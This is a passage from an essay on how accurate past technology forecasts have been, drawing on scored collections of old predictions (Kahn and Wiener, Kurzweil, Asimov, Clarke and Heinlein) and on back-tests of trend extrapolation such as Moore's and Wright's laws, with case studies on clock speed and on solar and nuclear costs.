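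## Collections of old forecasts that were scored afterwards

Researchers can avoid much of the selection effect in collections of famous predictions by scoring every item on a list written before the outcomes were known. In the invented example of 100 technologies, such a list would include the 50 that never reached the shops, so scoring it would give the true share of under-predictions.

Some selection bias remains, because researchers have to find the old forecasts first, and people are more likely to reprint those that proved accurate. Many old forecasts are also so vague that two fair-minded judges can disagree about them, so the score depends partly on how lenient the judge is. Forecasters can also raise their scores by predicting the obvious.

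Most lists also don't show whether technologies tended to arrive earlier or later than forecast, because their forecasts take the form "this will exist by that year". Suppose that for each of 100 technologies a forecaster names the year by which it is as likely as not to have arrived, and has no tendency to be too early or too late. About 50 will arrive by their dates and 50 afterwards, so a judge who checks each technology on its date will give this unbiased forecaster a hit rate of about half. The forecasts marked wrong will all be for technologies that came late, while any technologies that came early, perhaps by decades, will be counted as correct forecasts.

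### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, based on five years of work at the Hudson Institute, a think tank. A biographer of Kahn, quoted by the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, called it "the fundamental text" of futurology. The book lists 100 technical innovations that Kahn and Wiener considered "very likely" in the last third of the twentieth century.

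Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had eight reviewers rate the list, and they judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely. Holden Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, puts the share at about 45 percent. More than 55 percent of the innovations did not occur in the twentieth century. An innovation counted whether it appeared in 1970 or in 1999, so a forecast could not fail because the innovation came early, and every forecast that failed on timing was too optimistic.

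Kahn and Wiener called each innovation "very likely", which means more than an even chance. According to Karnofsky, the researcher Luke Muehlhauser reads the phrase as a probability of 90 to 95 percent. On that reading, Kahn and Wiener expected at least 90 of the innovations and got about half as many, a clear over-prediction. The result of 45 percent would be close to unbiased if they had meant an even chance.

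Albright found about 80 percent of the computing and communications forecasts correct, while no other field exceeded about half. He thinks this is because rising capability and falling cost were already visible trends in 1967 and then continued. Cheaper computers also let more people experiment with them, which helped keep the trends going. He published this explanation in 2002, two years before Intel's clock speeds stopped rising. It describes when trends are useful for forecasting, but doesn't show how to tell when they will end.

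Kahn and Wiener were therefore most accurate in the field that the 5 GHz example comes from. Even there, about one in five of their forecasts failed, which is more than you would expect of forecasts described as "very likely".

### Scoring early and late arrivals alike

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) used a fairer test of whether forecasts put events too early or too late. Each forecast named a year for an event and counted as a success only if the event happened close to that year. According to *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), the permitted error was 30 percent of the forecast horizon in either direction. A forecast made in 2000 for 2010 therefore succeeded if the event came between 2007 and 2013, and missed if it came in 2004 or 2016.

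About 38 to 39 percent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 percent of those for eleven years or more did, even though their windows were wider. Fye and colleagues tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. One of them, Carie Mullins, also wrote a related report for the US defence department in 2012. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), which summarises that report, quantitative trend methods predicted timing better than opinion did.

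Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to overestimate how long an event would take as to underestimate it. This is the most direct evidence in any of these studies on whether forecasters tend to expect change too early or too late. However, events that never happen have no final timing error, and leaving them out of the comparison makes forecasters look more cautious than they were.

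Forecasts about computers and robots were again more accurate than the rest. Fye and colleagues could not explain this from their data.

### Military technology in 2020

Kott and Perconti, of the US Army Research Laboratory, searched publications from the 1990s for forecasts of military technology in 2020. They extracted 81 statements from five sources, which ranged from a study by army officers to *The War in 2020*, a 1991 novel by Ralph Peters. Ten senior army scientists rated the statements in their own fields. A forecast counted as entirely true if, by 2020, such a system had passed its tests, gone on sale or entered use, even experimentally, anywhere in the world. Forecasts could also receive partial credit.

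The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensors, communications and other information technology averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, vehicles and other physical equipment averaged 0.65. Kott and Perconti tested this gap by counting the forecasts that were at least half right, which were 36 of the 38 about information technology and 30 of the 43 about physical equipment. A difference this large would arise by chance less than once in 200 times.

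Several of their choices affect these scores. They dropped the forecasters' caveats, so that "it is possible, if research succeeds" became "will be available", which makes the forecasters look bolder than they were. The statements also vary greatly in difficulty. One is that armies will use computers widely on the battlefield, while another is that soldiers will get around in an armoured exoskeleton. Some statements contradict each other. One forecaster expected no laser weapons on ground or air platforms by 2020, while two others expected an aircraft with a laser that could shoot down other aircraft, so at least one side had to be wrong.

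Kott and Perconti also report that 89 percent of the forecasts pointed to promising directions of research. They required only that a direction had seen significant advances and continuing investment, so Bhabha's forecast of fusion power would also count as a success.

The scores measure only how true each forecast was, but the wording shows whether a failed forecast predicted too much change or too little. Only five of the 81 statements are predictions that something will be unavailable or will not improve. The other 76 are predictions that something will exist, so they could fail only if the technology had not arrived. Fifteen statements scored less than half, and at least ten of those were over-predictions, because only five statements were negative. A few of these may still have come true, because the scientists rated them about two years before the target date.

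The average of 0.76 does not mean that the forecasters were usually too pessimistic. Many of the technologies may have arrived years before 2020, but that would not contradict the forecasts, which described what armies would have in that year and not when each item would first appear. The scoring rule explains part of the gap between this result and the 14 percent that Fye and colleagues found for long horizons. If someone in 1996 forecast a technology for 2020 and it arrived in 2008, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as right, but Fye and colleagues would count it as wrong because the technology arrived before their window, which would start in 2013.

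### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes 2009 and 2019 in detail. Stuart Armstrong broke these descriptions into separate predictions and recruited volunteers through LessWrong to rate each one as true, weakly true, weakly false or false, or to say that they could not decide. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) also uses Kurzweil as a case study.

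Volunteers rated Ray Kurzweil's 172 predictions for 2009 and found about as many true or weakly true as false or weakly false. For 2019, 34 volunteers rated 105 predictions. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that 12 percent were rated true, 12 percent weakly true, 10 percent undecided, 15 percent weakly false and 52 percent false.

Nearly all the failures were over-predictions. Kurzweil expected that by 2019 people would no longer use rotating hard drives, that computers would do most of the driving, and that most chips would be lattices of carbon nanotubes. Many of the misses were about virtual reality, including a claim that artificial touch would be "widely available and fully convincing". His forecasts were badly timed, even though IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports that he began studying technological change because he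 had noticed that technology businesses usually fail through bad timing, not because they cannot build the product.

The two rounds also allow a rough test of Amara's saying, since Kurzweil made both sets of predictions at the same time. He was too optimistic more often about 2019 than about 2009. If the saying held, his predictions for 2019 should have been less over-optimistic, or even too cautious. This is only one case, and the predictions and most of the judges differed between the rounds, but it contradicts the saying for a forecaster who was trying hard to avoid linear thinking.

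### Why the scores for the same man differ so much

Other people have scored Kurzweil very differently. His business partner Peter Diamandis repeated a claim that 86 percent of his predictions were right, which counts 115 of 147 as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct". In *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, the software engineer Dan Luu graded the Wikipedia list that Diamandis had cited. He found that only 4 of the 59 predictions he could rate, or 7 percent, were correct.

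Much of this gap comes from vague wording. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong's report on the first round, pointed out that "X is Y" can mean that X is Y always, usually, sometimes or at least once. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would use eyeglasses with built-in displays, and a generous judge could count that as correct after finding one user. Luu objects that pilots already wore such displays in 1999, so the prediction is pointless unless it means widespread use. Other passages barely make sense as predictions. A reader commenting on *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, the call for volunteers, quotes one about employees' own learning and asks what Kurzweil is talking about.

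Vague wording can also lower a score. Another commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* argued that a judge who misreads a prediction is scoring something close to a random statement about the future, and that most such statements are false.

Luu's score also depends on how he divides the text. Kurzweil wrote that by 2019 "massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms are in wide use". Neural networks were in very wide use by then, but genetic algorithms were not, so Luu marks the whole sentence false. A judge who split it would give Kurzweil one hit and one miss, and the hit was arguably among the most important predictions in the book. If a typical prediction has three independent parts, each with a 60 percent chance of being right, all three will be right only 22 percent of the time.

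Luu also criticises Armstrong's percentages because they are shares of all the ratings, not of the predictions. When Luu averaged the ratings for each prediction, only 3 of the 105 predictions (3 percent) came out as true, compared with 12 percent of the ratings. But averaging pulls every score towards the middle, so it also reduces the false share, from 52 percent of the ratings to 30 percent of the predictions (32 of 105). Luu's objection is stronger for the first round, in which each of the 172 predictions had about three ratings and only Armstrong rated them all. In the second round, 24 of the 34 volunteers rated every prediction, so the shares of the ratings give a reasonable picture of how the group judged the list.

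A true-or-false score also does not show how large a miss was. Kurzweil expected computers that make their own art and music to emerge in every field of the arts by 2019. Luu graded this false in 2022 and added that it was not even close in spirit. Within a few years, programs that generate pictures, songs and video were in common use, so Kurzweil was too early by a few years. The score counts this the same as his forecast that people in 2011 would gain more than a year of life expectancy every year, which still has not come true.

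### The dispute over Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Karnofsky wanted a sample of people who had thought about the future but were not famous for being right about it. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because people often call them the "Big Three" of science fiction. In 2022 the research group Arb collected about a third of their non-fiction and had contractors score the predictions in it. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb usually assigned each one the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions. The table shows predictions for 30 or more years ahead.

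| Author | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Correct, leaving out the ambiguous | Correct, counting the ambiguous as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

*Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022) gives Arb's verdict as "They weren't great, but weren't terrible either." Karnofsky agrees, and is most impressed by Asimov, who in 1964 correctly predicted that by 2014 only uncrewed ships would have landed on Mars and that people would be planning a crewed expedition. He finds Heinlein unserious. Heinlein wrote in one place that people would probably still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that they would have conquered it.

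Karnofsky also relies on Arb's ratings of difficulty, from 1 to 5. On the hard predictions, rated 4 or 5, Asimov was right in 48 percent of the clear cases, Clarke in 58 percent and Heinlein in 6 percent. Oddly, Clarke did better on hard predictions than on his predictions overall, possibly because the scorers rated difficulty after they knew the outcome. The highest rating was for "prescient" predictions, and people rarely call a failed forecast prescient.

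Luu thinks that many of the predictions Arb marked correct should not count. One is that people "may well" use the computer's ability to foster creativity to the fullest, which no outcome could have proved false. Another is a series of questions about how computers might affect professional sport. A third is that the harm from pollution will become more apparent with time. Luu would also count a near miss as a miss. But he accepts that the three writers would still score well above the futurists he graded himself.

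Luu assessed people on Wikipedia's list of futurists who had made enough old and specific predictions. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3 percent on the part of his 1997 book that Luu read, and Patrick Dixon, a writer on business trends, scored 10 percent for a 1998 book. Luu and Karnofsky mostly assess different forecasters, and Kurzweil is the only one they share.

Karnofsky and Luu also have different standards for success. Karnofsky wants to know whether forecasts about advanced AI deserve attention, so he asks whether thoughtful people can make interesting long-range predictions with a reasonable chance of being right. For that purpose, being right a third to half of the time may be enough. Luu asks whether anyone should rely on a particular forecaster's methods, and by that standard a forecaster who is right 7 percent of the time is of little use. Karnofsky accepts that past forecasters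 were overconfident.

Neither collection can show how an ordinary forecaster would have scored on the same questions. Few of the old predictions came with probabilities, and nobody made simple forecasts at the time to compare them with. Muehlhauser surveyed the evidence on long-range forecasting in 2019, and according to Karnofsky, his main finding was that such track records are hard to judge.

Karnofsky and Luu agree more about the direction of the errors than their verdicts suggest. Karnofsky calls Kurzweil "too aggressive overall", and Luu says that growth was slower than Kurzweil expected. Arb scored predictions only as right, wrong or ambiguous, but most of the wrong ones that Karnofsky quotes expected too much. Clarke wrote in 1949 that robot explorers would be "dotted all over Mars" before 1983. He also imagined factories that would use fusion power to extract metals from the sea,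 perhaps before the end of the century. Many of his correct predictions said that progress would be fairly unexciting. Although Clarke believed that too little imagination was the more common fault, he does not seem to have had it himself.

### Which methods worked

Luu blames most of the failures on forecasters who applied one big idea, often Moore's law, to every subject. Many futurists took Moore's law to mean that everything good about computers would double every 18 months. They were still writing this around 2000, when, as Luu recalls, undergraduate courses already taught that processor performance faced serious obstacles. In *Future Shock* (1970), Alvin Toffler invited readers to extrapolate the speed of travel, which had risen from 100 miles an hour in the 1880s to 4,000 soon after 1958. No passenger aircraft of the following decades came near that speed.

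A correctly predicted trend can also lead to a wrong forecast. Dixon foresaw that telephone lines would get cheaper and concluded that homes would have many of them by 2005. Lines did get cheaper, but people had little use for so many.

The physicist Gerard O'Neill is the most relevant of Luu's cases, because he reasoned much as people do about the 5 GHz processor. He examined past futurists and decided that most had underestimated technology, with spaceflight as a prime example, so he raised his own forecasts. In 1981 he wrote that by about 2010 there would be many space colonies, with new ones under construction every year. He may have been right about his predecessors, but he assumed that technology would exceed expectations again over the next few decades.

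The better forecasters in Luu's account knew their subjects in depth and studied their own mistakes. He gives a score of about 50 percent to nine predictions about software made in 2004 by Steve Yegge, a programmer who had worked at Amazon. He also praises the internal memos of Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s, though they are too vague about dates to score. Luu chose these examples from memory after the futurists had done badly, and he admits that this may bias the comparison. Yegge also mostly looked only five to ten years ahead, and he still expected change to come slightly sooner than it did.

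Pessimists were no more accurate. Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by saying that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. To the extent that better farming prevented this, he under-predicted technology. Kaku expected microprocessors to be obsolete by 2020, so he underestimated conventional chips and overestimated the optical, molecular and DNA computers he thought would replace them.

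### Did events come late or early?

| Collection | Years ahead | Share right | Direction of the misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener, 100 innovations | up to 33 | about 45% | late or never, the only timing error possible |
| Fye and colleagues | up to 10 | 38–39% | early and late equally often, across all horizons |
| Fye and colleagues | 11 or more | 14% | as above |
| Kott and Perconti, 81 military forecasts | 20 to 29 | 76% (average score) | not recorded; at least 10 of 15 clear misses late or never |
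| Kurzweil for 2009 | 10 | about half | not recorded |
| Kurzweil for 2019 | 20 | 24% of ratings true or weakly true | not recorded; nearly all late or never, judging by the wording |
| Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein | 30 or more | 44% of clear cases | not recorded |

None of these collections shows events usually arriving earlier than forecast. Where the direction of the error is known or can be inferred from the wording, events came late more often than early, except in the study by Fye and colleagues, where early and late arrivals were equally common. That exception deserves extra weight because the study is the only one in the table that counted early arrivals as errors.

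Further tentative evidence comes from TechCast, a project that polls experts on when technologies will reach 30 percent adoption. Kott and Perconti quote its average error as "+3/-1 years" for forecasts ten years ahead. If plus means late, as seems likely, late technologies missed their forecast dates by more, on average, than early ones did.

In one recent set of forecasts, professional forecasters overestimated how fast supercomputers would improve. They expected the fastest machine to perform 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations per second in 2023 and 4.1 × 10¹⁸ in 2025. The leading machine performed about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ in late 2023 and 1.8 × 10¹⁸ in November 2025, so the signed errors, measured in doublings, were −0.4 and −1.2. Forecasts by members of the public were also too high for both years. All these forecasts concern one quantity during one brief slowdown, so they add only a little to the evidence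 from the larger collections.

The collections leave out technologies that arrived without any of their forecasters mentioning them. These surprises would count as under-predictions, so omitting them makes over-prediction look more common. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps the most profound limitation, because an army can suffer as much from a weapon that nobody foresaw as from a predicted one that never came. Including the surprises would add little to the case of the processor, though, since engineers had been publishing forecasts of faster clocks for decades.

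## Back-tests of trend extrapolation against expert judgement

Scored collections of old forecasts show how often experts were right, but not whether a simple rule would have done better. A back-test can show this by running a fixed forecasting rule from every possible starting year and recording every hit and miss. Scoring the rule also doesn't require anyone to interpret vague wording.

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) back-tests trend extrapolation on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to Japanese beer. Its rule is a general form of Moore's law, in which cost changes by the same percentage each year. The method also gives a range for the likely error, so readers can tell an ordinary miss from a surprising one.

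### The random walk and its error

The model uses the natural logarithm of cost:

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + shock

The drift, μ, is the average yearly change. For solar panels it is −0.10, a fall of about 10 percent a year. The shock is a random number with mean zero and standard deviation K, the technology's yearly noise. For solar panels K is 0.15, so in about a third of years the price change differs from its average by more than about 15 percent.

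Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. Its main feature is that shocks last. If a shortage pushes a price 20 percent above its trend, the next forecast applies the usual percentage fall to the higher price. The more common method is to draw a straight line through the logarithms of past costs and assume that the price will return to the line. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk was more accurate on average, especially at short horizons.

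To make a forecast, they average the last *m* yearly changes and extend that average *h* years ahead:

forecast log cost = current log cost + *h* × estimated drift

The estimated drift depends only on the first and last values in the record, because the values in between cancel out. If a product's cost falls from $100 to $50 in five years, the forecast for five years after that is $25, regardless of how the cost moved in between.

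The forecast can miss for two reasons. New shocks accumulate after the forecast date, and a drift estimated from a few years of data is itself slightly wrong, which does more damage the further ahead it is extended. If the shocks are independent of one another, the formula is

expected squared error = K² × (*h* + *h*²/*m*)

The *h* comes from future shocks and the *h*²/*m* from the error in the drift. Taking the square root gives the typical size of a miss, shown here in multiples of K:

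| Years ahead | Drift estimated from 5 yearly changes | From 16 yearly changes | Drift known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 6.7 | 4.5 |

When a forecaster extrapolates twenty years ahead from five yearly changes, error in the drift estimate accounts for four-fifths of the expected squared error. The forecaster must also estimate K from the same short record. Farmer and Lafond allow for this by using Student's *t* distribution, which gives large misses a higher probability than the normal distribution does.

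### What the back-test found

For the main test, Farmer and Lafond based each forecast on only five yearly changes so that they could make more forecasts. They made 6,391, for up to twenty years ahead. Errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as they would have been if shocks were independent.

Their explanation is autocorrelation, which here means that an unusually good year tends to follow another good year, and a bad year another bad one. Such shocks pile up in one direction when independent shocks would partly cancel out. Farmer and Lafond let a share θ of each year's shock carry over into the next year's change, which turns the formula into

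expected squared error = K² ÷ (1 + θ²) × [(1 + 2θ(*m* − 1)/*m* + θ²) × (*h* + *h*²/*m*) − 2θ]

With θ at 0.63, the formula fits the observed errors well at nearly all twenty horizons. The forecast stays the same, but the range around it becomes about 1.4 times as wide on the logarithmic scale, so a forecaster who ignored autocorrelation would be overconfident.

Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 because it matched the forecast errors. When they estimated θ directly from the cost records, the average was only about 0.25, and a model with that value predicted errors that were too small. Some of the extra error may therefore have another cause, such as trends that change speed. Still, a single value of θ fit the errors at all twenty horizons, which it could easily have failed to do.

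Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in forecasts up to eleven years ahead. At longer horizons, extrapolation slightly over-predicted progress, though they warn that they had much less data there. Judging by the lengths of the records, 54 of the 121 forecasts for exactly twenty years ahead concern American milk, which has the longest series. Milk accounts for about a fifth of the forecasts across all horizons. The pattern of errors stayed much the same when Farmer and Lafond gave each technology equal weight, but the evidence of long-run bias still comes from a minority of the technologies, since only about twenty have records long enough for a twelve-year forecast and only nine for a twenty-year one.

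The sample also limits what the test can show about computers. Of the 53 technologies, 39 are chemicals or metals, many with records that end around 1970. Only four are computer or electronic hardware: transistors, DRAM, hard disks and laser diodes. Their costs fell by 30 to 44 percent a year, much faster than those of nearly all the other technologies, but also less steadily. Across the sample, technologies that improved faster tended to have larger shocks, and Farmer and Lafond did not know why.

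They had started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over their whole record, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and petrol. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop. Extending an early fall in cost would have over-predicted progress for technologies that later became more expensive, but this method excludes many such cases. The test shows that trends are fairly reliable for technologies that we already know kept improving. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) say in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that the inflation-adjusted costs of most technologies have stayed roughly constant.

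Within the sample, forecast errors shrank as the window of past data grew to 16 yearly changes, the longest that Farmer and Lafond tested in detail. If trends had often changed speed, including older data would have made the forecasts worse. Several of the records contain clear breaks, which add to the measured errors, but there were too few to make trends useless.

### Experience curves

Moore's law makes cost depend on time. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright proposed, in a study of aeroplanes, that it depends on experience, measured by how many units manufacturers have made so far:

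log cost = constant + ω × log cumulative production

In an experience curve, also called Wright's law, cost is proportional to cumulative production raised to the power ω. For solar panels ω is −0.38, so each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^−0.38, or about 0.77, a fall of 23 percent.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) back-tested six proposed laws on the costs of 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Farmer and Lafond describe it as roughly tied with Moore's. More complicated laws did not do better. With records this short, estimating an additional parameter often adds more error than it removes.

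*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) applied the random-walk method to experience curves for 51 technologies. The test gave the experience curves a large advantage by using the true figures for later production, which a real forecaster would not have. The experience curves still predicted only slightly better than a plain time trend. In the vast majority of cases, the two methods erred in the same direction and by a similar amount.

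The reason is that production of these goods tended to grow exponentially. If cumulative production grows at a steady rate *r*, then under Wright's law cost falls at the steady rate ω × *r*, which is Moore's law. For solar panels *r* is 0.318, so Wright's law implies a drift of −0.38 × 0.318 = −0.121, which matches the measured drift. Fluctuations in yearly output have little effect on this because one year's output is a small part of cumulative production. When output grows by about 10 percent a year and varies by about 10 percent around that trend, the growth rate of cumulative production varies by only about 2 percentage points.

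A forecaster who gets the same answer from a time trend and an experience curve therefore has only one piece of evidence. The methods give different forecasts only when production growth changes. If demand falls sharply, Wright's law predicts that costs will fall more slowly, while Moore's law predicts that they will keep falling at the same rate. If a government pays for a large increase in production, Wright's law predicts that costs will fall faster. That last prediction assumes that experience lowers costs, but the causation may partly run the other way, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

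### Extending the clock-speed trend from 2003

Clock speed illustrates how the method performs when a trend breaks. It is only an illustration, because Farmer and Lafond designed the method for costs, but the arithmetic works equally well for a quantity that rises. At the end of each year from 1993 to 2003, Intel's fastest PC chip ran at 66, 100, 200, 200, 300, 450, 800, 1,500, 2,000, 3,060 and 3,200 MHz. Speed therefore rose 48-fold in ten years, a drift of 0.388 on the logarithmic scale, or about 47 percent a year. Another ten years at that rate would have given about 155 GHz in 2013. The fastest PC chip that year ran at 5 GHz, so the error was −5.0 doublings.

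The noise, K, is the standard deviation of the yearly changes in the logarithm from the same list. These changes range from zero in 1996 to 0.69 in 1995, and K is 0.23. With ten yearly changes and a ten-year horizon, *h* + *h*²/*m* is 10 + 100/10 = 20. If shocks are independent, the typical miss is 0.23 × √20, or about 1.0 in the logarithm, which is a factor of 2.8. With θ at 0.63, the 20 becomes about 35 and the typical miss about 1.35, or a factor of 3.9. The actual miss was 3.4, a factor of 31.

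Ten yearly changes give only a rough estimate of the noise, so a comparison with other technologies is useful. Farmer and Lafond fitted the line K = 0.02 + 0.76 × rate, where K is the noise and the rate is the rate of improvement. For a technology improving as fast as clock speed did, the line gives a K of 0.31.

| Assumptions | K | 95% range for 2013 | Chance of 5 GHz or less |
|---|---|---|---|
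| Noise from yearly speeds, independent shocks | 0.23 | 15 to 1,600 GHz | 0.4% |
| Noise from yearly speeds, θ = 0.63 | 0.23 | 7 to 3,300 GHz | 1.6% |
| Noise from other technologies, θ = 0.63 | 0.31 | 4 to 6,100 GHz | 3% |

In the middle row, which follows the method most closely, the outcome fell about half a doubling below the bottom of the range. This is surprising but not extraordinary, because even if the model were exactly right, one or two of 53 technologies would miss by this much in one direction or the other. People discuss clock speed because it stopped growing, so it is not a random draw from the 53.

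The method avoids a bigger failure only because its range is so wide that it is nearly useless for planning. The range also includes speeds that any chip designer would have ruled out. At 155 GHz a cycle lasts 6.5 picoseconds, in which light travels about two millimetres, much less than the width of a processor. The 2001 industry roadmap forecast 19.3 GHz for 2013, which was two doublings too high but three doublings closer than the trend, even though the trend used two more years of data. The roadmap's planners knew that designers could not shorten the processor's steps much further, whereas the trend contained no information about how past gains were achieved.

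### Solar power and nuclear power

Solar power is the strongest modern case of under-prediction by experts. Way and colleagues examined 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from nine teams using integrated assessment models, which simulate the economy, energy use and climate together and inform the UN climate panel's reports. Costs fell by 15 percent a year, while the projected falls averaged 2.6 percent a year and none reached 6 percent.

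Over ten years, the average projected fall of 2.6 percent a year leaves 77 percent of the original cost, while the actual fall of 15 percent a year leaves 20 percent. The signed error of the average projection was therefore +2.0 doublings, and the error of the projection with the steepest fall was more than +1.4. Way and colleagues also compared outcomes with past solar cost projections from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. They chose the scenarios with the strongest climate policies and the fastest technical progress, and the projected costs were still consistently too high.

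Part of the cause is how researchers build the models. Many models include Wright's law, but modellers add a "floor" below which the cost of solar power can never fall, and limits on how fast countries can install it. They do this because a model that picks the cheapest energy source with full information about the future can otherwise switch the whole world to solar power implausibly fast as costs fall. But every such limit pushes the forecast towards slower change. Actual costs have repeatedly fallen below the floors, and Way and colleagues know of no empirical evidence that a floor exists.

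Social pressure may matter too. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they forecast an 80 percent fall in cost within ten years. A cost that falls 15 percent a year drops by about that much in a decade.

Modellers call their figures projections rather than forecasts, much as the chip industry called its figures targets. The distinction is reasonable, but governments use the figures to make plans that depend on future costs. The distinction also can't explain why the projections were too high even in the scenarios that assumed the fastest technical progress.

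Extrapolating the trend would have been more accurate than expert judgement, but it would also have underestimated how far solar costs fell. Solar panels had become about 10 percent cheaper each year since 1980. A forecaster who applied that rate to complete systems in 2010 would have had an error of about +0.8 for 2020.

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared trends with experts more directly. They took forecasts of 2019 costs for six energy technologies from expert elicitations, in which researchers ask specialists for a best estimate and a range of likely values. They compared these with forecasts from Moore's law and Wright's law that used only the data available at the time. The trend methods' central forecasts were closer to the real costs, and their ranges contained the real cost much more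 often. But both the experts and the trend methods underestimated progress in almost all of the six technologies.

This supports the argument that forecasts tend to be too cautious, and is stronger evidence than any anecdote because the experts gave numbers and dates. But the six results are not independent. Many governments subsidised clean energy during the same years, so one policy change could have made several forecasts wrong in the same direction. In CMCC's press release about the study, *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, the team warns that the study covers one period and a group of correlated technologies. The eleven clock-speed forecasts have the same weakness, although the surprise they shared in later years was a slowdown.

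Like solar power, batteries and wind power fell in cost by close to 10 percent a year over several decades. Way and colleagues back-tested experience curves on both, and most of the later costs were within the 95 percent range, provided that the forecaster knew how much people would build. The method did less well on electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen, because their record was short and erratic. Its ranges for them were very wide, correctly reflecting how unreliable the forecasts were. According to *Clean technology cost projections*, a data paper for energy modellers, many published projections remain too pessimistic, especially for solar power and batteries.

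Experts on nuclear power erred in the opposite direction. For several decades, forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by about a factor of three, a signed error of −1.6, according to an analysis by Mark Cooper that Farmer and Lafond cite. The real cost of electricity from new American reactors doubled or tripled over the period that Farmer and Lafond plot. Once that record existed, extrapolating it would at least have given forecasters reason not to expect a fall. Farmer and Lafond suspect that vested interests bias many expert forecasts. Nuclear power is a plausible example, since builders of power stations have reason to quote low prices. Experts on solar power seem to have been cautious for other reasons.

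The table compares expert forecasts with trend forecasts in the three cases where both are numerical. In the first and third, both forecasts start in the same year. In the second, the trend forecast starts in 2003 and the roadmap's forecast starts in 2001.

| Forecast | Experts' error | Error of the continued trend |
|---|---|---|
| PC clock speed in 2000, from 1989 | +2.6 | +2.5 |
| PC clock speed in 2013, from 2001 or 2003 | −2.0 | −5.0 |
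| Cost of solar power systems in 2020, from 2010 | +2.0 | +0.8 |

Trend extrapolation and expert judgement erred in the same direction each time. Extrapolation was clearly more accurate for solar power but much less accurate for the second clock-speed forecast. Raising expert forecasts on the assumption that experts are too cautious would have reduced the errors for solar power but increased them for nuclear power and later clock speeds.

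Trends can also fail when used to predict how much of a technology people will use. In a 2015 paper, Farmer and Lafond extrapolated the growth of solar energy and found that it could supply 20 percent of the world's energy by 2027. They compared this with an IEA scenario in which solar panels supplied 16 percent of electricity in 2050. Solar power supplied about 7 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, and electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use, so the extrapolation will be far too high. The IEA's figure now looks cautious. Farmer and Lafond offered their calculation as a rough illustration and warned that production seems more likely than cost to depart from its exponential trend.

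### When to prefer experts

Extrapolation has done best on the unit costs of mass-produced goods with many years of data. Experts tend to give ranges that are too narrow. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) cites reviews of past technology forecasts in which the real value fell outside the experts' ranges too often. In the comparison by Meng and colleagues, experts also generally gave narrower ranges for 2030 than the trend methods did.

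Experts learn from trends, but sometimes only partly. The Berkeley Lab's *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* attributes specialists' lowered cost forecasts to the reductions of the previous five years. Yet a fall of 37 to 49 percent by 2050 is only about 2 percent a year, far slower than the nearly 10 percent a year that Way and colleagues report for past decades. It will take many years to learn whether the specialists know of limits that the trend does not reflect or are repeating the mistake made about solar power.

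A new technology has no trend to extend, so forecasters must rely on some form of judgement, and it matters what they ask the experts. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a design is and how much engineers must adapt it to each site, instead of forecasting its cost. Researchers then look up how fast costs fell for earlier technologies with similar ratings. For solar panels, onshore wind turbines and concentrated solar power, the resulting ranges overlapped with the actual costs by 83 to 100 percent. The raters may have known how these technologies had turned out, so the method still needs a test on costs that nobody knows yet.

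The ratings reflect a real difference between solar and nuclear power. A factory makes millions of nearly identical solar panels and can improve the process with each batch. Builders of a nuclear power station work on one large site for years, often with a design altered for that site, and have few chances to apply what they learn. This difference was visible long before the costs diverged, although it isn't enough to predict how far apart they would move.

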